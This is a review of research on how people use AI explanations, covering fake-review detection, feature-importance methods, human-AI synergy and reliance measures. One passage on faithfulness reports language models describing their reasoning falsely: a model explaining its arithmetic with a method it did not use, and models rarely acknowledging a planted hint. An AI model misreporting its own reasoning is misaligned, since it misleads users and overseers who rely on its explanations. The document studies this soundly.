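# Evaluating human-AI collaboration when people use explanations of model predictions

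## How people use explanations of model predictions

Machine-learning models advise people on questions such as which abnormalities an X-ray shows, whether a claim in the news is true, and whether a customer review is fake. Many of these systems also show an explanation with the prediction, meaning information intended to convey why the model made the prediction or why it is right. The field that develops methods for producing explanations is called explainable AI. To test whether explanations help, researchers give them to some people, withhold them from others, and compare how well the two groups do.

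The person and the model form a human-AI team. Both work on the same case, and the person usually makes the final decision. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes this work as a cycle in which an input arrives, the AI recommends an action that may be wrong, the person decides, and the environment returns a reward. The reward depends on the decision, on the best available action, which nobody knows yet, and on costs such as time. Any explanation arrives with the recommendation. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) write the prediction and explanation as the outputs of two functions. The model f turns an input x into a prediction ŷ = f(x), and the explanation method E turns the prediction and input into an explanation z = E(ŷ, x).

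### One review, from input to outcome

Spotting fake hotel reviews is a standard test task in this research. The usual dataset has 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by paid online workers who imagined a stay. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) includes a review that begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!", then praises a gorgeous, tidy room and promises a return visit.

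That text is the input. The model is a linear classifier, a simple, older kind of model. It gives every word a fixed weight, adds up the weights of the words present, and labels the review according to which side of a threshold the total falls on. Here it predicts "deceptive". The explanation colours the ten words with the largest weights. Red words count towards deceptive ("ask", "back", "be", "Chicago", "I", "my", "will") and green words count towards genuine ("on", "that", "very"). Darker shades mark larger weights.

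A system may also show a number to help people judge how far to believe it. This can be the model's accuracy over a whole test set, such as 87%, which stays the same for every review, or a confidence score for the individual case. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checking system that displayed confidence scores, for instance a verdict of "False" with 31% certainty.

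Suppose a reader finds the tone of the Chicago review sincere and clicks "genuine", but the model correctly predicted that it was fake. A paid worker invented the stay. Researchers can score the reader's decision because they know who wrote each review, which a travel site seldom does. However, as *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020) points out, the fakes come from people who had never been to the hotel, so a model may be detecting ignorance of the building rather than deceit.

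In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) gave this task to 80 online workers in each condition, with 20 reviews per worker. Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time, which is close to chance. Seeing the predicted label raised their accuracy to 61.9%. Accuracy was 72.5% when the label came with highlighted words, and 74.6% when it came with a statement that the machine is about 87% accurate. The highlights therefore helped nearly as much as encouraging people to trust the machine.

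Part of the gain had little to do with which words were highlighted. People followed the model's prediction on 78.7% of reviews when they saw the real highlights, and on 73.4% when the same number of words were highlighted at random. Even with random highlights, people followed the prediction more often than when they saw only the predicted label. Since the model was right 87% of the time, almost anything that made people follow it more would have raised their scores.

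### Kinds of explanation

Applied to the Chicago review, the main kinds might look like this (only the first reproduces what the participants saw):

- Feature importance scores the parts of the input: "Chicago", "my" and "will" pushed this review towards deceptive.
- Similar examples show past cases: here are the genuine review and the fake review that most resemble this one.
- A counterfactual gives a change that would alter the prediction: had the writer named a street and not the city, the model would have answered "genuine".
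- A written rationale argues in sentences: the review praises the stay warmly but describes almost nothing inside the hotel.
- Cited evidence points to a document: the hotel's records show no booking under this name.

The older experiments mostly use feature importance, which assigns each of the n words a score (a₁, …, aₙ). For a linear classifier, the weights can serve as scores, but a neural network has no such weights. Sun (2026) surveys other ways to compute the scores in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The simplest is to delete or mask a word and measure how much the model's output changes. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the review, records the model's output on each, and fits a small linear model to those records. The coefficients of the small model are the scores.

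SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A word's score is its average contribution over all the orders in which the words could join the text. Suppose a model puts the chance of deception at 0.5 with neither "Chicago" nor "my" present, 0.7 with "Chicago" alone, 0.6 with "my" alone, and 0.9 with both. "Chicago" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so it scores 0.25. "My" adds 0.1 or 0.2 and scores 0.15. The two scores sum to 0.4, the full rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The words add only 0.2 and 0.1 on their own, so they have a larger effect together, but a reader who sees two coloured words cannot tell this. Sun gives this failure to show interactions as the reason for newer methods that score pairs or groups of words.

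One advantage of counterfactuals is that anyone with access to the model can run them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied a language model that misstated the range of a short function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the parameters to a and b, the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts. It had relied on the parameter names instead of following the arithmetic.

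Written rationales have become more common with language models, which produce them easily. They include chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Rationales often come with cited evidence, which can give the person new facts. In one case from Warren and colleagues, the claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as was used to build it. According to the rationale, the claim misrepresents a quotation. In the original, a windmill at a good site generates that much energy in three years or less. Two source documents were one click away.

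All of these are local explanations, meaning that each concerns a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, so it can prepare people for cases they have not seen yet. Lai and colleagues gave some participants a list of rules, including that fake reviews use more superlatives and that genuine ones say more about the layout of rooms. Other participants saw ten reviews, chosen to represent the model's patterns, with the telling words highlighted.

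### Faithful explanations and useful ones

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Sun adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps a person reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision.

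The Chicago highlights are about as faithful as an explanation can be, since the weights are the model. Yet a reader who sees "Chicago" in red has no idea why a city's name should be suspicious. (The reason, according to Lai and colleagues, is that people who imagine a trip tend to mention the city where a real guest would mention particular places.)

An explanation can also misdescribe how a model reached its answer and still help a person check that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers traced the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size with features that calculate. When asked for its method, it described the schoolbook procedure of adding digits and carrying the one. That is a false account of what the model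 did, but the procedure is still a good way for a person to check that the answer is 95.

Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness matters. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that it is largely irrelevant to the quality of people's decisions, because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Barez and colleagues worry that people will believe unfaithful explanations. They cite an experiment in which researchers planted an answer in the prompts given to two models from early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only about 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

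The two positions are more compatible than they seem. A person who can check the sum doesn't need to know how the model did it. But if they can't check the answer, they have to judge whether the model is reliable here from its explanation alone, and an invented explanation is misleading.

### Three uses, three outcomes

The most studied use of explanations is deciding whether to accept the model's advice. The person looks at a case, sees the prediction and explanation, and gives an answer. Success means better final decisions. The most demanding standard is synergy, where the person and the AI do better together than either does alone.

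A second use of explanations is to check outputs the model is unsure about. The reviewer has to find errors without spending too long on correct outputs. Warren and colleagues studied a similar task, in which 208 people chose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research" on eight claims. Participants used correct predictions 73% of the time and incorrect ones 36% of the time. The kind of explanation made no detectable difference to either figure, but it did change how much participants read. They opened all the evidence documents 83% of the time without a rationale, against 55% and 57% with the two kinds of rationale. A study that recorded only decisions would have missed this difference, though reading less is an improvement only if it doesn't cause people to miss errors.

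Explanations can also train people to do a hard task themselves. Evaluations of this use measure how well people perform after the AI's help is removed. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, people who had studied rules or examples with explanations reached about 60% accuracy on new reviews on their own, while the models scored above 85%.

Developers and auditors use explanations too, to find faults in a model or to judge whether its reasoning will hold up on new data.

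| Use | User | Outcome to measure | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting advice | Person making the final decision | Accuracy of final decisions; right advice followed and wrong advice rejected | People who see the prediction without the explanation; also the person alone and the AI alone |
| Checking uncertain outputs | Reviewer of selected outputs | Errors caught, correct outputs rejected, time per output | Reviewers of the same outputs without the explanation |
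| Training | Learner | Accuracy on new cases without the AI | Learners who practise for the same time without explanations |

A person can succeed by the criterion in the first row and fail by those in the other two. In Lai and Tan's experiment, a participant who copied every prediction would have scored about 87%, higher than any group tested, but would have caught none of the model's errors and might have learned nothing about fake reviews.

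The choice of comparison group matters as much as the choice of outcome. A study that compares people who see a prediction and an explanation with people who see neither will attribute any effect of the prediction to the explanation. Guo and colleagues define the behavioural value of an explanation as the change in performance it causes when added to what people already see.

### When the advice appears

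In a sequential design, the person decides first, sees the AI's advice, and may then revise. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) used this design for hotel reviews. Participants read the review alone, judged it and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Then they saw the AI's advice, with ten words highlighted by LIME, and judged the review again. Some experiments add a stage. For example, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) records one answer after the prediction and another after the explanation, to separate their effects. In a concurrent design, the advice is on the screen from the start.

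Sequential designs, in which participants answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward, are now the most common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a sequential protocol and 4 a concurrent one, with some using both. Recording a first answer lets researchers see directly whether the advice changed a participant's mind. In a concurrent study, a person who agrees with the AI might have given the same answer without it.

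Researchers can still estimate the effect from a control group that works without AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) divides the shift towards the AI's answer by the shift that was possible:

acceptance rate = (agreement with advice − agreement without advice) / (1 − agreement without advice)

If 40% of the control group and 70% of the advised group give the AI's answer to a case, the rate is 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%. This estimate describes groups, so it cannot be used to identify which individuals changed their minds.

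The timing of an AI's predictions also affects how people respond to them. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. When the AI marked a finding as present, radiologists who saw the mark from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had first committed to a diagnosis. The second group revised only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI.

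On findings where experts usually agree, seeing the AI first improved accuracy when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and reduced it when the AI was wrong (62% against 66%). Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%, while the AI alone scored 94%. The sample was too small to show whether differences of a point or two were real, but the pattern matches earlier work that *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises. Seeing advice first pulls people towards it, even when it is wrong, while experts who see it second can ignore an AI that is more accurate than they are. A sequential experiment therefore gives a clear measure of reliance, but it may understate how much people will rely on advice they see immediately in daily work.

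### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. Raees and Papangelis note that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Older papers use these terms loosely. For example, Lai and Tan use "trust" for the share of reviews on which people followed the machine, which is a measure of reliance.

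Across all participants in Warren and colleagues' study, trust ratings correlated with use of the AI's predictions at r = 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Even that figure is doubtful, because they also report negative correlations within each of their three groups. The groups did not differ detectably in trust or reliance, so a positive overall correlation is hard to reconcile with three negative ones.

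More reliance is not always better. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance and rejecting right advice is underreliance, and a change that reduces one can increase the other. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right on 75% of trials. How often people followed its advice varied with how the advice was presented, but how well they told right advice from wrong did not.

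## Comparing the team with the person and the AI working alone

In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, people with the model's help did far better than people working alone, but far worse than the model alone. Whether such a team counts as a success depends on whether it is compared with the person or the model.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two standards. If H, AI and HAI stand for the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the human-AI team, then:

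augmentation: HAI > H

synergy: HAI > max(H, AI)

Lai and Tan found augmentation without synergy. Many papers call synergy "complementary performance", and a few use "synergy" for any gain over the person alone, so it helps to check which baseline a paper used.

To show that explanations improve a team's performance, a study needs a third baseline in which people see the AI's predictions without explanations. Suppose people score 70% alone, the AI scores 80% alone, and people who see predictions with explanations score 84%. This team has synergy because it outperforms both the person and the AI, but if people who see only the predictions also score 84%, the explanations added nothing. If people instead score 74% with predictions alone and 78% with explanations added, the explanations helped, but the AI would have been more accurate without the person.

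In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) compared people who made decisions without AI, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Predictions tended to make people more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations made a further difference.

Comparing the team with the AI alone matters just as much. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviews eight earlier studies of explanations and team performance. In all seven that had figures for the person, the AI and the team, the AI alone did better than the team. On a nutrition task, for example, people scored 46% alone and 74% with the AI, which scored 75% by itself. When people estimated house prices, the model's help reduced their average error from $331,000 to $232,000, but the model's own error was $200,000.

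### One hundred cases

Some arithmetic shows what a team has to do to achieve synergy. Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, with these results:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 10 |

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 60, only the person is right on 10, only the AI is right on 20, and both give the same wrong answer on 10. The person alone scores 70 and the AI alone scores 80. If the team keeps every shared answer and chooses between the two when they differ, it gets the 60 shared right answers and misses the 10 shared wrong ones. A team that always chose correctly on the 30 disagreements would score 90.

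This ceiling depends on how much the errors overlap, which can't be worked out from the two scores alone. A person with 70 and an AI with 80 might instead both be right on the same 70 questions. The AI would then be right whenever the person was, and the ceiling would be 80. If they were both right on only 50, they would never both be wrong, and the ceiling would be 100.

To compare the team with the AI, let c be the number of AI errors that the team puts right, and d the number of correct AI answers that it overturns. The team's score is then

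80 + c − d

and it beats the AI only if c is greater than d. This holds for any team, whether or not it keeps shared answers, because departing from the AI can only repair an error, spoil a correct answer, or swap one wrong answer for another. The same reasoning applies to the person's score: the team beats the person if it puts right more of the person's errors than it spoils of their correct answers.

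The condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the person keeps their answer in 80% of the disagreements where they are right and 50% of those where they are wrong (a relative self-reliance of 80% and a relative AI reliance of 50%). The person clearly has some idea when to listen to the AI. Yet the team corrects 8 of the AI's errors and overturns 10 of its correct answers, so it scores 78, which is augmentation without synergy. If the person kept their answer in only 25% of the disagreements where they were wrong, the team would overturn 5 correct answers and score 83.

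Only the AI is right on 20 questions, and only the person is right on 10. For the team to do better than the AI alone, the person must therefore be more than twice as likely to keep their answer when it is right as when it is wrong. The wider the gap in accuracy between the AI and the person, the better the person must be at judging when to keep their answer.

### An experiment with evenly matched partners

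Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that the team would have a fair chance of doing better than either alone. One task was to judge whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative, and another was to do the same for 50 Amazon book reviews. The third was to answer 20 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, trained for each task. It got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right.

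About 100 online workers took part in each condition. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence from the start, either without an explanation or with one of these:

- an explanation of the answer the AI favoured;
- explanations of its two leading answers, so that people also saw the case against its advice;
- an adaptive explanation, which covered one answer when the AI was confident and two when it was not.

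For the review tasks, the explanations highlighted words chosen by LIME or passages chosen by one of the researchers. For the LSAT task, the explanations were short written arguments, either adapted from a test-preparation book or written by a researcher. Participants learned the correct answer after each question. On the review tasks, they earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they could not achieve by copying the AI.

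On all three tasks, the teams did better than either the person or the AI working alone. On beer reviews, people averaged 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw its answer and confidence averaged 89%. People who also saw an explanation of the favoured answer averaged 88%, and no kind of explanation produced a significant gain over confidence alone on any task. This was true even of explanations prepared by a researcher, although people rated them well. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the adaptive version of these explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

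The averages hid two opposing effects. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's favoured answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In terms of the 100 cases, people overturned fewer correct answers but also corrected fewer errors. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct. Book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations improved accuracy there by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those errors without help, and the researchers suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

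In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) re-analysed the data and calculated how much better the teams could have done. They pooled the conditions with AI help because explanations had made no difference to accuracy. Their ceiling is the score of a team that takes the AI's answer whenever it is right and does as well as people working alone when it is wrong.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Ceiling |
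|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 96.9% |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 97.8% |
| LSAT questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 85.5% |

The teams achieved 38%, 36% and 21% of the possible gain over the better partner. The figures imply that, per 100 judgements of beer reviews, teams corrected about 12 of the AI's 16 errors and overturned about 7 of its 84 correct answers, which explains their 5-point lead over the AI.

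Yet people working alone would have got about 14 of those 16 right. On all 23 questions that the AI got wrong across the three tasks, people did worse with its advice than without it. The teams did better overall because the AI was right more often than it was wrong, and its advice helped when it was right.

Riedl and Weidmann also tested whether the result would hold with different questions. When they treated the questions as a sample, they still found synergy on both review tasks. For the LSAT, the estimated advantage was 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 9.9. The twenty LSAT questions are too few to establish that people and this AI achieve synergy on logical reasoning in general.

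### Averages over many experiments

Bansal and colleagues chose conditions that favoured synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to see how often synergy occurs more widely. They measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored about 2.3 points below its baseline.

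On average, teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (synergy, g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (augmentation, g = 0.64). Both findings come from the same experiments, so a paper that reported only the comparison with people would have made AI assistance look like a clear success.

Explanations made no significant difference to either outcome. Average synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them, and average augmentation was 0.62 with them and 0.65 without. This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison because experiments with and without explanations also differ in their tasks, participants and models, any of which could mask a benefit. Still, it is consistent with what Bansal and colleagues found when they randomly assigned people to conditions.

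*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Max Schemmer and colleagues, found that people who received AI predictions with explanations performed better than people working alone. But it found no effect of explanations when it compared them with predictions alone. The apparent benefit of explanations came from the predictions that accompanied them.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, augmentation was 0.53. Synergy could be calculated for only 171 of the effect sizes, fewer than one in ten, because the rest came without a measurement of the AI alone. Average synergy for those 171 was −0.35. The newer experiments therefore show much the same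 pattern as the older ones, though the evidence on synergy is limited.

In the 2026 analysis, augmentation was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), which tentatively suggests that explanations help. But the analysis was exploratory and was not corrected for multiple comparisons. Experiments with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks.

Averages like these are a poor guide to any particular system. In the 2024 data, about 98% of the variation in the synergy results reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) links some of the variation to whether participants received feedback. Synergy also varied by type of task, averaging −0.27 for decisions and 0.19 for tasks such as writing, though the second figure is based on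 34 effect sizes and was not significantly different from zero. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work, such as letting the AI handle some cases by itself.

### Which partner is stronger

The largest difference that Vaccaro and colleagues found depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate. Synergy averaged 0.46 when people were more accurate and −0.54 when the AI was. Augmentation averaged 0.40 when people were more accurate and 0.74 when the AI was, because a more accurate AI gives people more help, although it is also harder for the team to outperform.

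*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) compares how well people detected fake hotel reviews and identified birds in photographs, alone and with an AI. In both tasks the AI was simulated and set to answer 22 of 30 items correctly (73%), but participants were told it was 90% accurate. On fake reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%. On birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so the team did better than either the person or the AI alone.

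Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another, simpler reason may be that people who make the final decision tend to start from their own judgement. If they are better than the AI, accepting a little good advice is enough for synergy. If the AI is better, they have to give up many of their own answers just to match it.

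The 90% on birds appears to come from people who saw "behaviour descriptions", short warnings about the kinds of item on which the AI does badly, for instance that it confuses two species 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues report synergy on birds only for this group. People who saw only the AI's answers were worse at telling two species of woodpecker apart than people who had no AI.

A third task in the same study, classifying satellite images, shows that people who are more accurate than the AI do not always benefit from its help. People scored about 90% alone and the AI was again 73% accurate, but neither its answers nor the warnings significantly changed people's overall accuracy. They could already spot the AI's errors, and its answers added little to their own judgment.

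Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this kind of reasoning into theorems. For a team that keeps shared answers, they prove that synergy occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

- Human correction: the team follows the person against a wrong AI more often than against a right one.
- Algorithmic correction: the team follows the AI against a wrong person more often than against a right one.

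In the 100 cases, the team that scored 83 followed the person correctly 8 times and wrongly 5 times, and followed the AI correctly 15 times and wrongly twice, so it meets both conditions. The team that scored 78 followed the person correctly 8 times and wrongly 10 times, so it fails the human correction condition. If the AI is more accurate than the person, only human correction needs checking, because algorithmic correction follows from it. If the person is more accurate, only algorithmic correction needs checking, because it implies human correction.

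Real teams sometimes abandon an answer that the person and the AI both gave. Campagner and colleagues extend the result to cover these cases. Each condition must then hold by more than the number of shared right answers that the team changes to wrong ones, minus the number of shared wrong answers that it corrects.

They applied the conditions to seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then gave a final answer. The last two columns below correspond to c and d and are sums of the studies' published counts.

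| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Team | AI errors put right | Correct AI answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
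| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

Every team did better than the doctors alone, but only the last three achieved synergy. Those are also the three studies in which the doctors were more accurate than the AI, the same pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. Some of the differences are small. The team in the inflammatory lesions study fell short of the AI by 21 judgements out of 4,480, which could easily be chance.

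Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four studies a "dominance trap". They argue that when an AI is much better than its users, the users come to rely on it too heavily and stop correcting its errors.

In these studies, however, the teams failed to achieve synergy mainly because doctors rejected good advice. In the bleeding study, the doctor was initially wrong and the AI right in 1,025 judgements, and doctors kept their wrong answer in 649 of them (63%). In the knee study, doctors kept 84% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Doctors rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one. In the 485 judgements in the bleeding study where the doctor was initially right and the AI wrong, doctors kept their answer in 410 (85%). The trap may exist elsewhere, particularly where people see the AI's answer before forming their own, but these data are not good evidence for it.

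An explanation that simply makes the AI's advice more persuasive would probably have helped the doctors in the bleeding study, but it would do harm if given to people who already accept too many of the AI's errors.

### What stronger models do to the standard

Arithmetic alone makes synergy harder to achieve as models improve. Suppose the AI gets 98 of the 100 cases right and the person still gets 70. At best, the person is right on both cases that the AI gets wrong, which leaves 30 cases where only the AI is right. For the team to beat the AI, the person must then be more than 15 times as likely to keep their own answer when it is right as when it is wrong, compared with more than 2 times in the original example. A team could therefore fail this test even if the person had very good judgement about when to trust the AI.

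*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis predate frontier language models and mostly involved classifiers, so the effect sizes may not apply to current systems. It also argues that when the AI is already better than people at decisions with checkable answers, adding people has repeatedly made the outcome worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully.

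The comparison may turn out differently when the person and the AI converse, since the person can influence what the AI answers. In another part of their study, Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People averaged 55.5% alone, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 71% alone. People working with GPT-4o did better than either. Even those who worked with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% alone, did much better than people alone.

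People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, which they could not have done by copying fixed AI answers. A ceiling like the 90 in the 100 cases assumes that the AI's answers are fixed. But with a good prompt, a model may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, and a person may use part of the model's reasoning to find an answer that neither had at the start.

Riedl and Weidmann counted a question as unsolvable if the AI got it right at most half the time, so the AI may sometimes have supplied the right answer even to these questions. Both models are also far weaker than current ones, and people have less to add to a stronger model's answers on questions of this kind.

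Synergy is the natural standard when an organisation could let the AI decide alone. Bansal and colleagues argue that a rational developer would deploy a team only if it adds something. But Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI does not share human values. For example, if a doctor has to sign every diagnosis, the practical question is whether the doctor does better with the AI than without it.

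A team can also fall short on accuracy and still be worth having, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that 2 of the AI's 20 errors in the original example are dangerous and count as 50 units of harm each, while every other error counts as 1. The AI alone then does 18 + 100 = 118 units of harm. A reviewer who catches both dangerous errors but turns 10 correct answers into minor errors lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, but also reduces the harm to 28 units. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) propose also measuring whether people keep their skills and whether anyone can trace who was responsible for a decision.

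Augmentation is an easy standard to meet, however, because anyone less accurate than the AI can meet it by copying all of the AI's answers. If the law requires a human decision because the AI might be wrong, copying its answers defeats the law's purpose. A study that uses augmentation as its goal should also report how many of the AI's errors people correct.

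## Measuring whether people follow the AI at the right times

To count the AI errors that people correct, researchers have to track individual decisions. In a sequential experiment, the person makes a first decision on each case, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. The two decisions and the advice can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns. Researchers use three conflicting sets of labels for these patterns.

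Under the traditional view, only the advice and the final decision count, and any decision that is neither overreliance nor underreliance is appropriate. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed the appropriateness view, which also uses the first decision and covers only cases where the person and the AI start out disagreeing. In the same year, Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed the dominance view, which covers all eight patterns and separates helpful from harmful outcomes. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, line the three up as follows:

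| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | (left out) | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | (left out) | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
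| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | (left out) | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | (left out) | Beneficial reliance |

"Overreliance" means something different in each view. If the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, that is overreliance in the traditional view, even if the person never looked at the advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude this case and use "over-reliance" only for people who switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. In the dominance view, over-reliance can be beneficial, as when a person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

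Casolin and colleagues object that the traditional view ignores what people would have decided without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether the AI's advice led someone to abandon a right answer or the person could not have solved the case anyway.

The appropriateness view also misses the harm an AI can do by agreeing with someone, because it leaves out cases where the two give the same answer. For example, a doctor who wrongly thinks a scan is clear may not ask a colleague for a second look after seeing that the AI agrees.

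### Two teams with the same score

Take again the 100 questions, of which the person and the AI both get 60 right, only the AI 20, only the person 10, and neither 10. If the team never abandons a shared answer, its score is

60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR

RAIR, relative AI reliance, is the share of the 20 cases in which the person switches to the AI's right answer. RSR, relative self-reliance, is the share of the 10 in which the person keeps their own right answer. A compliant team with a RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.2 scores 60 + 18 + 2 = 80. A selective team with a RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.8 scores 60 + 12 + 8 = 80. The two teams score the same, even though the selective team corrects eight of the AI's errors and the compliant team corrects two, because the selective team also rejects more good advice.

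The common measures give these results for the two teams, and for a person who ignores the AI completely:

| Measure | Formula | Compliant team | Selective team | Person who ignores the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right final decisions / all decisions | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Agreement fraction | final decisions matching the advice / all decisions | 96% | 84% | 70% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements | 87% | 47% | 0% |
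| Overreliance (traditional) | wrong advice followed / all wrong advice | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Underreliance (traditional) | right advice rejected / all right advice | 2.5% | 10% | 25% |
| RAIR | wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer / wrong first answers where the AI was right | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| RSR | right first answers kept against wrong advice / right first answers where the AI was wrong | 20% | 80% | 100% |
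| Accuracy after initial disagreement | right final decisions after disagreement / initial disagreements | 67% | 67% | 33% |

The agreement and switch fractions don't depend on whether the AI's advice was right. Agreement also counts cases where the person and the AI give the same answer by coincidence, so the person who ignores the AI still agrees with it 70% of the time. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) calls both measures insufficient. It reports four medical studies, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, in which agreement was as high as 81% but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied considerably.

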